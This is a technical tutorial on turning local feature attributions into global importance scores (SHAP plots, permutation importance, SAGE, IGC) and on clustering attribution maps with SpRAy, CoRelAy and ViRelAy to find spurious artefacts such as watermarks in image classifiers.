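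Per-class means preserve direction and suit questions such as which columns count towards "default" among people who did default. A watermark on 2% of a class's images would still almost vanish in the class's mean. The user should record whether "class" refers to the true or the predicted label, since this determines which group misclassified rows fall into.

The normalized mean gives every row the same weight, which can reverse the ranking produced by the mean absolute score. Suppose two features score (10, 0) in one row and (0.01, 0.09) in nine others. The mean absolute scores are about 1.01 and 0.08, which puts the first feature ahead, but the normalized means are 0.19 and 0.81. The mean absolute scores show which feature has the large effects, while the normalized means reflect the typical row, where both scores are small.

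All four scores depend on the mix of rows as well as the model. In the PyTorch forum thread *Global explanations in captum?*, ccarmel asked for global methods and was told that users can aggregate row-level attributions, but that the result is tied to the data. If only one patient in ten coughs, the same tree has mean absolute scores of 4 for fever and 9 for cough, so cough looks more than twice as important as fever instead of 25% more important.

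### A ranking that changes with the rule

Choices in the local method carry over to the global scores. For the two inputs of Captum's toy network, with Zennit's epsilon rule in the second layer and one of two rules in the first, the mean absolute LRP scores are:

| First-layer rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.296 | 0.886 | 3.103 |
| Z-plus | 0.985 | 0.886 | 2.414 |

The second-ranked feature is $x_2$ under the epsilon rule and $x_1$ under z-plus. The two rules agree completely on the first input. On the second, the effects of $x_1$ through two neurons cancel, but z-plus ignores one of them, so $x_1$ scores 0 under epsilon and −1.377 under z-plus.

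These scores were computed using the output score as the starting relevance. If the user starts from a one-hot vector instead, each row's scores are divided by its output, which is about twice as large for the second row as for the first. The z-plus averages then become 0.293, 0.386 and 0.667, and $x_2$ returns to second place. The change in ranking therefore requires both a different rule and the larger weight of the second row. A published ranking should state the rule, the starting relevance and the formula for the average.

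### SHAP's bar and beeswarm plots

SHAP draws its two main summaries from the same matrix of scores:

```python
sv = explainer(X)            # rows × columns
shap.plots.bar(sv)
shap.plots.beeswarm(sv)
```

For a classifier with one set of scores per class, the user first selects a class, for example with `sv[:, :, 1]`.

The bar plot has one bar per column, and the bar's length is the column's mean absolute SHAP value. For the fever-and-cough tree, the bars are 25 and 20 long. By default the plot shows at most ten bars, and if there are more columns, the last bar is the sum of the remaining ones. A long last bar means that many columns with small scores matter when taken together.

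The beeswarm plot has one line per column, with one dot per data row. A dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, and its colour shows the column's value in that row, from blue for low to red for high. The plot stacks dots that would overlap vertically, so a line is thicker where SHAP values are common. The lines are ordered by mean absolute SHAP value unless the user sets another order.

For fever, the red dots are at 30 and 10 and the blue dots are at −30 and −10. This shows that fever always raises the risk, and the two positions for each colour show that its effect depends on something else. The bar plot shows neither. A beeswarm plot also shows a rare but large effect as a few dots far from the rest. Passing `order=sv.abs.max(0)` moves the columns with such dots to the top.

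The colours are less helpful for columns without a natural order, such as an occupation code. The plot also doesn't connect dots from the same row, so it can't show, for instance, whether the patients with large fever scores also have large cough scores.

### Ablating a feature across the dataset

The averages so far describe what moves the model's output, which is different from what improves its accuracy. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) separates attributions of the "output", the model's prediction, from attributions of the "gain", the reduction in error over the dataset. At the time, the main tree packages used gain by default for global importance.

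Users can answer either question with ablation, depending on which number they record. In Captum's *Feature Ablation*, the function to explain normally returns one output per row, but it can also return a single number for the whole batch. If that number is the average loss (the error measure that training minimizes), each feature gets a global score for its effect on accuracy. Captum subtracts the ablated value from the original one, so useful features get negative scores unless the function returns the negative loss.

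A full dataset rarely fits in one batch, so Captum provides a data-loader wrapper, `DataLoaderAttribution`. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms don't explain the calculation in detail, but the wrapper appears to be based on feature ablation. It seems to ablate a feature in every batch, accumulate the model's outputs, and compare the accumulated result with that of an unaltered run.

The result then depends on how it accumulates the outputs. If it keeps one output per row, the scores are still local. If it reduces the outputs to a mean, the result is a signed mean, so opposite effects cancel. If it reduces them to a metric such as accuracy, the result is a global score that no average of local output scores could provide. A test with two rows shows which case applies. When ablating a feature changes one output by +1 and the other by −1, the local scores are +1 and −1, while the score for the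 mean output is 0.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles a column among the rows and measures how much the loss $\ell$ grows:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x^{(k,i)}), y_k\bigr) - \ell\bigl(f(x_k), y_k\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $y_k$ is the true value for row $k$, and $\tilde x^{(k,i)}$ is row $k$ with its value in column $i$ replaced by the value from another row chosen at random. The method needs no baseline because every substituted value comes from the data. But shuffling ignores correlations between columns, so it creates impossible rows, as interventional SHAP does. If two columns are identical, the model may also compensate for shuffling one by using the other.

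In the fever-and-cough example, suppose that every patient's true risk equals the tree's output, as Lundberg and Lee assume, so the squared-error loss starts at zero. Shuffling fever doesn't change the predictions for patients without a cough. Half of the patients with a cough get the wrong fever value, and their predictions are off by 80. The average loss rises to $\frac{1}{4} \times 80^2 = 1{,}600$. Shuffling cough instead raises it to 2,050.

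These scores add up to 3,650, but a model that always predicted 25 would have a loss of only 1,425. Permutation importance has no completeness property, so its scores aren't shares of a total. Both scores include the joint effect of the two symptoms, and shuffling a column gives the model wrong values, which raises the loss more than hiding the column would.

Captum's `FeaturePermutation` class, built on its ablation code, shuffles values within each batch, so a batch of one row raises an error. If the dataset is sorted by class and the loader doesn't shuffle it, each batch contains a single class. The method then swaps values only among rows of that class, and a column that separates the classes perfectly can look useless. By default, `FeaturePermutation` measures changes in the output. To compute permutation importance as defined above, the user has to pass a function that returns the loss.

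### SAGE

SAGE, which the first section introduced, applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in loss. With $f_S(x)$ as the model's average output when it knows only the features in $S$, and $\bar f$ as its mean prediction, that reduction is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X), Y)\bigr]$$

In the example, the constant prediction of 25 has a loss of 1,425. Knowing only fever lowers it by 400, knowing only cough lowers it by 625, and knowing both lowers it to zero. Fever's score is 600, the average of 400 and $1{,}425 - 625 = 800$. Cough's score is 825.

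Tree packages report gain, which credits each split's reduction in error to the column used for that split. This tree splits on cough first, so cough gets 625 and fever gets 800. Gain therefore ranks fever first, while SAGE, permutation importance and the mean absolute SHAP value all rank cough first.

*iSAGE* (2023), which adapts the method to streams of data, distinguishes the SAGE values from their estimator, a sampling procedure. The estimator works like this:

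1. Draw a random row with its true label, and a random order of the columns.
2. Start with the mean prediction and compute its loss.
3. Reveal the row's columns one at a time. After each, fill in the unknown columns from background rows, average the outputs, and compute the new loss.
4. Credit each column with the drop in loss when it was revealed.
5. Repeat with other rows and orders, and average the credits.

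One feature order per row is enough, because averaging over rows also averages over the orders. With 30 columns, 100 background rows and 10,000 draws, the procedure needs about 30 million model outputs, whereas KernelSHAP would need 2.1 billion to explain 10,000 rows one by one. Covert and colleagues likewise note that averaging SHAP values of the loss, which gives similar results, requires explaining every prediction.

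The order of operations in step 3 affects the scores. If a program computes the loss for each filled-in row and then averages, the scores in the example double to 1,200 and 1,650, because the random fill-ins add their own errors. The formula that Sarpong and Commey print for SAGE doesn't specify the order, so an implementation is worth testing on a small case like this one.

Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score, including SAGE values, to select columns without further argument, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. For example, if a column appears twice, the two copies share the credit, so both can rank below a weaker column and be dropped, even though keeping one of them would be the best choice. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* adds that SAGE gives most features some importance, so the list of "important"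 ones can become too long to use.

### Integrated Gradient Correlation

Lelièvre and Chen's Integrated Gradient Correlation (IGC) divides up the correlation between the model's outputs and the true values. The score of feature $i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \phi_{ki}\,(y_k - \bar y)$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the outputs and the true values. In words, it is an average of local scores in which rows with high true values count positively and rows with low ones count negatively. A feature scores well if it raises the output where the output should be high and lowers it where it should be low.

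The scores $h_i$ sum to the correlation between $f$ and $y$ for any local method that satisfies completeness, meaning that the local scores of each row sum to $f(x_k)$ minus a constant. Adding up the $h_i$ then gives the covariance of $f$ and $y$ divided by their standard deviations. The constant drops out because $y_k - \bar y$ averages zero. If the local scores are already stored, computing the $h_i$ needs no extra model runs. In the fever-and-cough example, using SHAP values as the local scores gives 0.42 for fever and 0.58 for cough, which sum to the correlation of 1.

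For a classifier, $y$ is 1 for rows of the chosen class and 0 for all others. If the class makes up a share $p$ of the rows, the formula simplifies to

$$h_i = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_f}\,\bigl(\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{in}} - \bar\phi_i^{\,\text{out}}\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the feature's mean score inside the class minus its mean score outside it. It therefore uses the scores that the output for "4" gives to images of other digits, whereas per-class means don't specify what to do with them. Lelièvre and Chen concede that correlation isn't the ideal measure for class probabilities but found that it worked in practice.

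The main test uses brain scans of eight people who looked at over 70,000 photographs in total. A network predicts each photograph's contrast and a measure of how fine its detail is from activity at nearly 20,000 points in each half of the visual cortex. The correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.56 for contrast and 0.59 for detail. For contrast, the first visual area, V1, has strongly positive scores, while the next areas, V2 to V4, have negative ones. For detail, the scores are spread more evenly, with more weight on higher areas.

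Lelièvre and Chen argue that V2 to V4 have negative scores because they correct V1 where it overestimates the contrast. This is plausible but can't be proved from the scores, which might also mean that the model would do better without these areas. Retraining the model without them would test this by showing whether the correlation falls.

The IGC paper also applies the method to a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy. Many of the highest scores fall outside the strokes, for example in the empty centre of the 0, where ink would point to another digit. Two other architectures gave nearly the same maps, and so did replacing Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on 1,000 images. The maps used 32 random baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per image and output, about 20 times Captum's default. The accompanying Python package, igc, reads the inputs, true outputs and baselines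 from data loaders.

### What moves the output and what improves accuracy

All the measures except gain rank cough first in the example because the model is perfect. They give different results when the model is imperfect. Suppose someone rescales the tree so that every output is twice as far from the average of 25, while the true risks stay the same. A patient with both symptoms then gets 155, and one with neither gets −25.

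| Measure | Fever, cough: original | Fever, cough: rescaled | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20, 25 | 40, 50 | How far does the feature move the output? |
| Permutation importance | 1,600, 2,050 | 3,200, 4,100 | How much worse does this model get with wrong values? |
| SAGE | 600, 825 | 0, 0 | How much does the feature improve on a constant prediction? |
| IGC | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.42, 0.58 | How much does the feature help the output follow the true values? |

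The rescaled tree has a loss of 1,425, the same as always predicting 25, so SAGE has no improvement to divide. Permutation importance doubles because scrambling the inputs makes a bad model worse. IGC ignores scale, as correlation does. A bank that wants to know which columns drive its decisions needs the first measure. A bank deciding whether to pay for a data source needs something closer to the third, though retraining without the source would test this directly.

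### Uncertainty by resampling

A global score computed from a sample of rows has a sampling error. The bootstrap estimates it by drawing $n$ rows with replacement from the stored ones, recomputing the global scores, and repeating this many times:

```python
n = len(S)
boot = torch.stack([S[torch.randint(n, (n,))].abs().mean(0)
                    for _ in range(1000)])
low, high = boot.quantile(torch.tensor([0.025, 0.975]), dim=0)
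share = (boot[:, 0] > boot[:, 1]).float().mean()
```

The model doesn't run again, so this takes seconds. `low` and `high` give a 95% interval for each feature, and `share` is the fraction of draws in which feature 0 scores higher than feature 1. For IGC, each draw must keep a row's scores, output and true value together, and recompute the means and standard deviations. If the data has several rows per patient, the user should draw patients with all their rows, because rows from one patient resemble each other and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

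In the toy network, the ranking changed because the scores were averaged over only two inputs, one of which happened to have a very small $x_2$. The README draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so simple integrals give the mean absolute scores over all possible inputs. These are (0.67, 1.5, 2.67) with the epsilon rule and (1, 1.5, 2.33) with z-plus, so $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ under both rules. With z-plus, $x_1$ ranks above $x_2$ in about a quarter of all samples of two inputs.

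The bootstrap wouldn't have caught this. With only those two rows, it puts $x_1$ ahead three times out of four under z-plus. Resampling can only reuse rows from the sample, so the sample must be large enough to resemble the population.

With 25 rows and typical results under z-plus, the 95% intervals would be about 0.77 to 1.23 for $x_1$ and 1.16 to 1.84 for $x_2$. The interval for their difference runs from 0.09 to 0.91 and excludes zero, although many readers would take the overlap between the separate intervals to mean that the order is uncertain. To compare two features, the user should resample their difference.

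The bootstrap holds the local scores fixed, so it misses the noise from a random background or from sampled orders. Recomputing a few hundred rows with another seed shows how large that noise is. Scikit-learn's `permutation_importance` reports a standard deviation over repeated shuffles, which doesn't include the variation from the choice of rows. The error bars that Lelièvre and Chen draw for brain areas show differences between the eight people. None of these measures the variation that comes from training the model. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different columns because they started from different random weights, so measuring how much the global scores vary requires training several networks.

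## Clustering attributions to find groups of predictions

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups images with similar attribution maps, which can reveal cues that a global average hides. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced the method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) then adapted it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

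SpRAy normally handles one class at a time, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, which form about 840,000 pairs. All 1.28 million images would form 820 billion pairs.

### SpRAy on five maps

For each class, the user:

1. computes an attribution map for every image, for example with Zennit
2. pools each map to a coarser grid and normalizes it
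3. links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours
4. builds a matrix called the Laplacian from these links, and computes its eigenvalues and eigenvectors
5. counts the eigenvalues near zero to estimate the number of groups
6. clusters the maps by their entries in the eigenvectors
7. optionally draws the maps as points in two dimensions.

In an example with five photographs of horses, pooling reduces each attribution map to two numbers. One is the relevance in the upper part of the picture, where the horse is, and the other is the relevance along the bottom edge, where some photographs have a copyright notice.

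| Map | Upper part | Bottom edge | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 5 | 2 | 18 | (0.1, 0.9) |

With $k = 1$ and Euclidean distance between normalized maps, the links are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. The graph has two separate parts, and the smaller one contains maps 4 and 5, whose predictions rely on the notice. Without normalization, maps 2 and 4 become neighbours only because both have low totals. The links 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–5 then join all five maps in one chain, so the notice group is no longer separate.

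The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The Laplacian is their difference:

$$L = D - A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now give each map a number $x_i$. Multiplying out shows that

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{links } i\text{–}j} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

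For an eigenvector of length 1, this sum is the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that any two linked maps have the same number. Here (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) both have this property, and the five eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of separate groups.

Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so users look for eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap. For example, if two groups have 50 maps each, every map is linked to all others in its group, and a single link joins the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, and 50 or more for the rest. The two eigenvalues before the jump still clearly indicate two groups.

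The clustering step uses a table called the spectral embedding, in which each column is one of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and each row is a map. In the example, maps 1 to 3 have the row (1, 0) and maps 4 and 5 have (0, 1), so any clustering algorithm can separate the two groups. Map 3 has the same row as map 1, even though 40% of map 3's relevance is on the bottom edge. Software may rescale or mix the two columns, but maps in the same group still have identical rows.

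The ImageNet study uses a normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which adjusts for maps that have many links. In the example, its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, so two are again zero.

The number of neighbours, $k$, limits how small a group SpRAy can isolate. With $k = 2$, map 3 becomes the second neighbour of both map 4 and map 5. The eigenvalues become 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5, with only one zero. A group with $k$ or fewer members always has links to maps outside it. For example, a user who sets $k$ to 10 can't get a completely separate group for a watermark that appears on eight images.

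### Ranking classes by separation

A person can look through the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but not easily those of 1,000. The ImageNet study therefore ranks classes by a score, $\tau$ (tau), for how well their clusters separate. In one dimension, the separation of a single clustering is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ the overall mean. For the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 12}, $R$ is 50/4 = 12.5. For {0, 2} and {4, 6}, it is 8/4 = 2. With more dimensions, a method called Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the clusters separate best. The study computes $R$ on the spectral embedding for several clusterings of the same class, and $\tau$ is the average.

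### Building the pipeline in CoRelAy

CoRelAy calls each action a processor, for example computing distances or running k-means. A task is a step in a pipeline and has a default processor, which the user can replace. This code, shortened from the preprint by Anders and colleagues, replaces the processors for two tasks and keeps the defaults for the others:

```python
with h5py.File("spray.h5", "a") as fd:
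    cache = HashedHDF5(fd.require_group("proc_data"))
    pipeline = SpectralClustering(
        embedding=EigenDecomposition(n_eigval=8, io=cache),
        clustering=Parallel([
            Parallel([KMeans(n_clusters=k, io=cache)
                      for k in range(2, 21)], broadcast=True),
            TSNEEmbedding(io=cache),
        ], broadcast=True, is_output=True))
    clusterings, tsne = pipeline(maps)
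```

The pipeline computes eight eigenvectors, clusters their rows into 2 to 20 groups, and uses t-SNE to display them in two dimensions. `Parallel` passes the same data to several processors but runs them one after another, so it doesn't save time. The preprint's original code needs two corrections. Its `range(2, 20)` stops at 19 clusters, not the 20 in the caption, and it imports NumPy as `np` but then calls `numpy`, which raises an error.

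Every processor with an `io` argument saves its result under a hash, a short code computed from the input data and the settings. If the user later asks for up to 30 clusters, CoRelAy loads the eigenvectors and the old clusterings from the file and computes only the new clusterings. If the user changes the pooling, the input data changes, so everything runs again. Editing the code of a custom processor doesn't change the data or the settings, so CoRelAy may return the old result unless the user deletes the cache.

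The same analysis in scikit-learn, with SciPy for the Laplacian, is also short:

```python
A = kneighbors_graph(maps, n_neighbors=10)
A = ((A + A.T) > 0).astype(float)     # links count in both directions
values, vectors = np.linalg.eigh(laplacian(A).toarray())
embedding = vectors[:, :8]
labels = KMeans(n_clusters=4).fit_predict(embedding)
points = TSNE().fit_transform(embedding)
```

CoRelAy uses scikit-learn for k-means and t-SNE. Scikit-learn's own pipelines can also cache results, so according to the software paper by Anders and colleagues, CoRelAy mainly saves the work of programming SpRAy and the interface to ViRelAy. For a single class and a few plots, the six lines above are enough. CoRelAy is more useful for repeating the analysis across many classes or settings, or for exploring the results in ViRelAy. Anders and colleagues also consider Luigi and Apache Airflow, which schedule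 large jobs, but find that SpRAy is usually light enough to run on one machine, even on ImageNet.

### ViRelAy's files and interface

A ViRelAy project has five parts. Most of them can be in HDF5, a file format for large numerical arrays.

| Part | Format | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Image folder with a subfolder per label, or HDF5 | Images under `data`, labels under `label` |
| Label map | JSON | Number and name of each label |
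| Attributions | HDF5 | Maps under `attribution`, with `label` and `prediction` |
| Analysis | HDF5 | `index`, `embedding` and `cluster` for each category |
| Project file | YAML | Names, display size and paths to the other files |

If all images have the same size, the dataset is a single array of samples × channels × height × width. Otherwise, each image has its own array, stored under its ID. A category is usually a class, and its `index` lists the images that belong to it. Checking a few entries by hand can catch mistakes in `index`, which would pair points with the wrong images. In the example, CoRelAy's cache identifies results by hash, but ViRelAy reads named groups, so users may need a short export step.

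Each project contains the maps from only one attribution method. To compare two LRP composites, the user creates two projects and switches between them with tabs.

In the browser, the user selects an analysis, a category, a clustering and an embedding. ViRelAy then draws one point per image, coloured by cluster, next to a plot of the eigenvalues. Selecting points or a cluster shows the images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps over grey versions of the images. The overlay helps match relevance to objects in the picture, while very fine heatmaps are easier to read on their own. The user can save a selection as a file or share it as a link, so a colleague can check the same images.

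Small clusters far from the rest are the best place to start, because they may come from a cue that only a few training images have. The user looks for something the images in the cluster share, then checks whether the heatmaps highlight it. Even if they do, the cluster only suggests what the model relies on, so the next step is to test this by editing the images. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes this kind of test as changing one factor while holding everything else constant.

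### Horses, copyright notices and aeroplanes

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming their source. A Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, recognized horses with high accuracy, but its heatmaps often focused on the tag. SpRAy found four groups of horse predictions in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*:

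- a horse, usually with a rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a landscape-format picture.

Editing the pictures confirmed that the tag affected the predictions. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the predictions of a neural network trained on the same data.

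In their software paper, Anders and colleagues repeat the analysis with CoRelAy and ViRelAy. In the t-SNE plot, the bird class forms one even cloud, while the horse class has several small clusters outside the main one. Each small cluster contains images with a slightly different copyright notice, which the heatmaps highlight. This shows that the software works on a known problem, but it is weaker evidence that a user would find an unknown one, because the researchers knew what to look for.

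The aeroplane class in the 2019 study is a better example of discovery. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding was also plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when SpRAy showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

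### Artefacts in ImageNet

For the ImageNet study, Anders and colleagues analyzed VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They found several groups of images with unintended cues, or artefacts:

| Class | What the images in the group share |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Almost the same computer-drawn lid on a white background |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a watermark at bottom right |
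| Garbage truck | A watermark at bottom left |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole | Mannequin heads |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

To test $\tau$, the researchers looked for artefacts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher $\tau$ was a good sign of an artefact. Within the random classes, the ranking was close to chance, which the researchers attribute to the small number of artefacts there. A high $\tau$ is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but some low-scoring classes also had artefacts, so a low $\tau$ doesn't justify skipping one. The researchers decided themselves what counted as an artefact, and other people might judge differently.

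They then tried to remove the artefacts in two ways. Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) pastes the artefact into training images of other classes, so that it no longer indicates a particular class, and continues training. The researchers did this for ten epochs on 100 classes, alongside a control model that they trained further without the pasted artefact. They tested both models on validation images that all contained the artefact:

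| Artefact | Result with the artefact in every image |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle, cutting pattern | Control collapses, A-ClArC reaches about 50% accuracy |
| Carton, Chinese characters | A-ClArC clearly better |
| Stole, mannequin head | A-ClArC slightly better |
| Garbage truck, watermark | Both only slightly affected |
| Carton, small corner watermark | Little effect on either |
| Stole, rounded corners | Little effect on either |

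A-ClArC did no visible harm on the original validation images. The garbage-truck images formed a distinct group and their heatmaps highlighted the watermark, but pasting the watermark into every image barely changed the accuracy. A clear cluster therefore doesn't show how much an artefact affects predictions on other images.

The other method, projective ClArC (P-ClArC), needs no retraining. It trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with and without the artefact. The classifier's weights give a direction for the artefact, and P-ClArC fixes the activations along that direction at the average for clean images. In one test, adding the mannequin-head direction to the activations of all images lowered the average normalized logit of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48, and P-ClArC raised it to 0.87.

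This test is partly circular, because it removes the same direction that it added. The researchers acknowledge this and also compare heatmaps. For most artefacts, the heatmaps show less relevance on the artefact after the correction. The rounded corners in the stole class were harder to isolate because every affected picture shows the same person in the same blue stole, so the learned direction mixed the corners with the stole.

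They also applied P-ClArC to two known artefacts. In a set of skin photographs, colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles, so a model might call a dangerous lesion harmless because of a plaster. Adding the plaster direction at one layer lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction restored it to 0.96. The other artefact was shirt collars, which a gender classifier associated with men. The correction worked well on pictures of men, the only pictures used to learn the direction, but the collar became more important on some pictures of women, and overall accuracy fell.

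### Artefacts that the clusters miss

Researchers can measure how often SpRAy misses an artefact by planting one themselves, because they then know which images are affected. In the ImageNet study, Anders and colleagues first used handwritten digits. For each of ten networks, they coloured 20% of the training images of one digit and left the rest white. They coloured every test image to see whether the network had learned the colour, then ran SpRAy with four neighbours and two clusters.

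SpRAy separated the coloured images for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy on the coloured test images was below 30%, so it had clearly learned the colour. For the digit 1, the colour confused the network relatively little. For the digit 8, the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but $\tau$ was close to zero, so someone relying on $\tau$ would have overlooked the problem.

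Searching for outliers in the activations instead of the attributions can also fail. The same study put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and applied an outlier detector to the network's activations. The detector's area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose to 1.00 when the patched images came from other classes and were relabelled as aeroplanes. A relabelled cat is easier to detect because it has little in common with the other images in the class, while a patched aeroplane still resembles them. The study didn't run SpRAy on these networks, so it doesn't show whether clustering attributions would have done better.

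In the software paper of January 2026, Anders and colleagues ran a similar test with SpRAy. They trained networks to distinguish each CIFAR-10 class from the class before it, which gives ten two-class settings. In each setting, they trained a clean network on the original images and a poisoned one on images where half of one class had a grey 2-by-2-pixel box in the top left corner. They ran five trials with different starting weights, for 100 networks in total. For the test, they put the box on every image of the other class.

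The poisoned networks were less accurate than the clean ones in every setting, so they had learned to use the box. If SpRAy detected this reliably, $\tau$ should also have risen in every setting, but it rose considerably in some and not consistently across them all. The paper describes this as in line with expectations, and the result supports $\tau$ as a weak indicator. It also means that SpRAy can miss an artefact that is present in half of a class and lowers accuracy.

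Real use is harder than this test. The researchers could compare each poisoned network with a clean one, but a user has only one network and must judge its $\tau$ with nothing to compare it to. Natural artefacts are also often rarer. The source tags, for example, appear on a fifth of the horse pictures. The box was perhaps hard to detect because it covers only 4 of 1,024 pixels, so other differences between the maps could easily outweigh it.

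A SpRAy analysis that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of artefacts. Users can test their setup's sensitivity by adding a small mark to, say, 5% of the images in one class, retraining the model, and checking whether the marked images form a cluster. If they don't, the analysis would probably miss a similar natural artefact.

### Settings that change the clusters

Pooling reduces noise and computation, but it can remove the artefact. If the user averages a map over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a 2 by 2 box makes up only a sixteenth of its block. Summing the colour channels is just as risky. In the digit experiment, the researchers kept the channels separate because colour was the artefact. For a new dataset, it is worth running SpRAy on both coarse and fine maps.

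The distance measure determines which maps count as neighbours. Besides Euclidean distance, the software paper mentions the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images. Euclidean distance compares maps cell by cell, so it can place two maps far apart when they highlight the same artefact in different positions. Suppose each map has four cells, one per corner, and all the relevance falls on a watermark. The map is (1, 0, 0, 0) if the watermark is at top left and (0, 0, 0, 1) if it is at bottom right. These maps are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, as are any two maps that highlight different corners for unrelated reasons. This may be why the source tags in portrait and landscape pictures formed separate groups. An artefact that appears in a different place in every image may not form a group at all.

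The number of clusters also affects the result. K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the maps have no distinct groups. HDBSCAN, which the CIFAR-10 check used, determines the number from the data and can leave points unclustered, but it has a setting for minimum cluster size. The ImageNet study tried 2 to 32 clusters. With 32 clusters for swimming trunks, the two that contributed most to the separation contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The bare upper bodies came third, so a user who looked only at the most distinct cluster would have missed them.

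Plots made with t-SNE need particular care because the method is designed to keep near neighbours together but doesn't preserve larger distances or the density of the points. A wide gap between two clusters therefore doesn't mean that their maps are very different, and t-SNE can produce clumps from random data. The original version of SpRAy computed the plot from the links between maps, while the ImageNet study computes it from the spectral embedding so that the plot agrees better with the clusters. Users should still repeat the plot with other random seeds and perplexities (perplexity is t-SNE's setting for the size of a neighbourhood). They can also check whether an apparent group corresponds to a small eigenvalue.

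### Clustering by concept instead of position

One solution for artefacts that move is to cluster the relevance of a convolutional layer's channels, which respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. If $R_{c,u,v}$ is the relevance of channel $c$ at position $(u, v)$, adding up the positions gives one number per channel:

$$R_c = \sum_{u,v} R_{c,u,v}$$

Suppose one channel responds to lettering and another to horses. Two pictures with the same watermark in opposite corners might both have the relevance vector (0.7, 0.3), so their distance is 0 instead of $\sqrt{2}$. Summing the output of Captum's `LayerLRP` over height and width gives these vectors, which CoRelAy can then cluster.

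Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which the package zennit-crp implements, treats channels as concepts in this way. It can also restrict LRP's backward pass to one channel, so that the heatmap shows only where that concept contributed. To help users interpret a channel, CRP collects the images in which the channel had the most relevance. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) then groups the concept vectors of a class and represents each group by a typical example, or prototype. A new prediction that is far from every prototype is unusual and worth checking. According to the software paper, users can build PCX pipelines in CoRelAy.

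The best layer to cluster depends on the artefact. The ImageNet study also ran SpRAy on hidden layers, though without reducing the maps to one number per channel. The laptop and mountain-bike classes separated best at the input, where their artefacts always occupy the same pixels. Swimming trunks, whose artefact looks different in every picture, separated best at a hidden layer. Summing each channel over positions would also discard information if the position itself is the cue, as with padding at the border. It is therefore safer to cluster both the input maps and the concept vectors when the kind of artefact is unknown.

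A single channel can also respond to several unrelated patterns, so the concept vectors may mix an artefact with valid evidence. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) addresses this by searching for combinations of channels, called subspaces, that separate the model's strategies. One subspace distinguished images with the Chinese characters from those without them, with an AUC of 0.909. The paper proposes correcting the model by subtracting the relevance of such a subspace from the prediction, but finds that the subspace still contains some valid evidence, especially against the class.

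## Comparing attributions across methods, libraries and models

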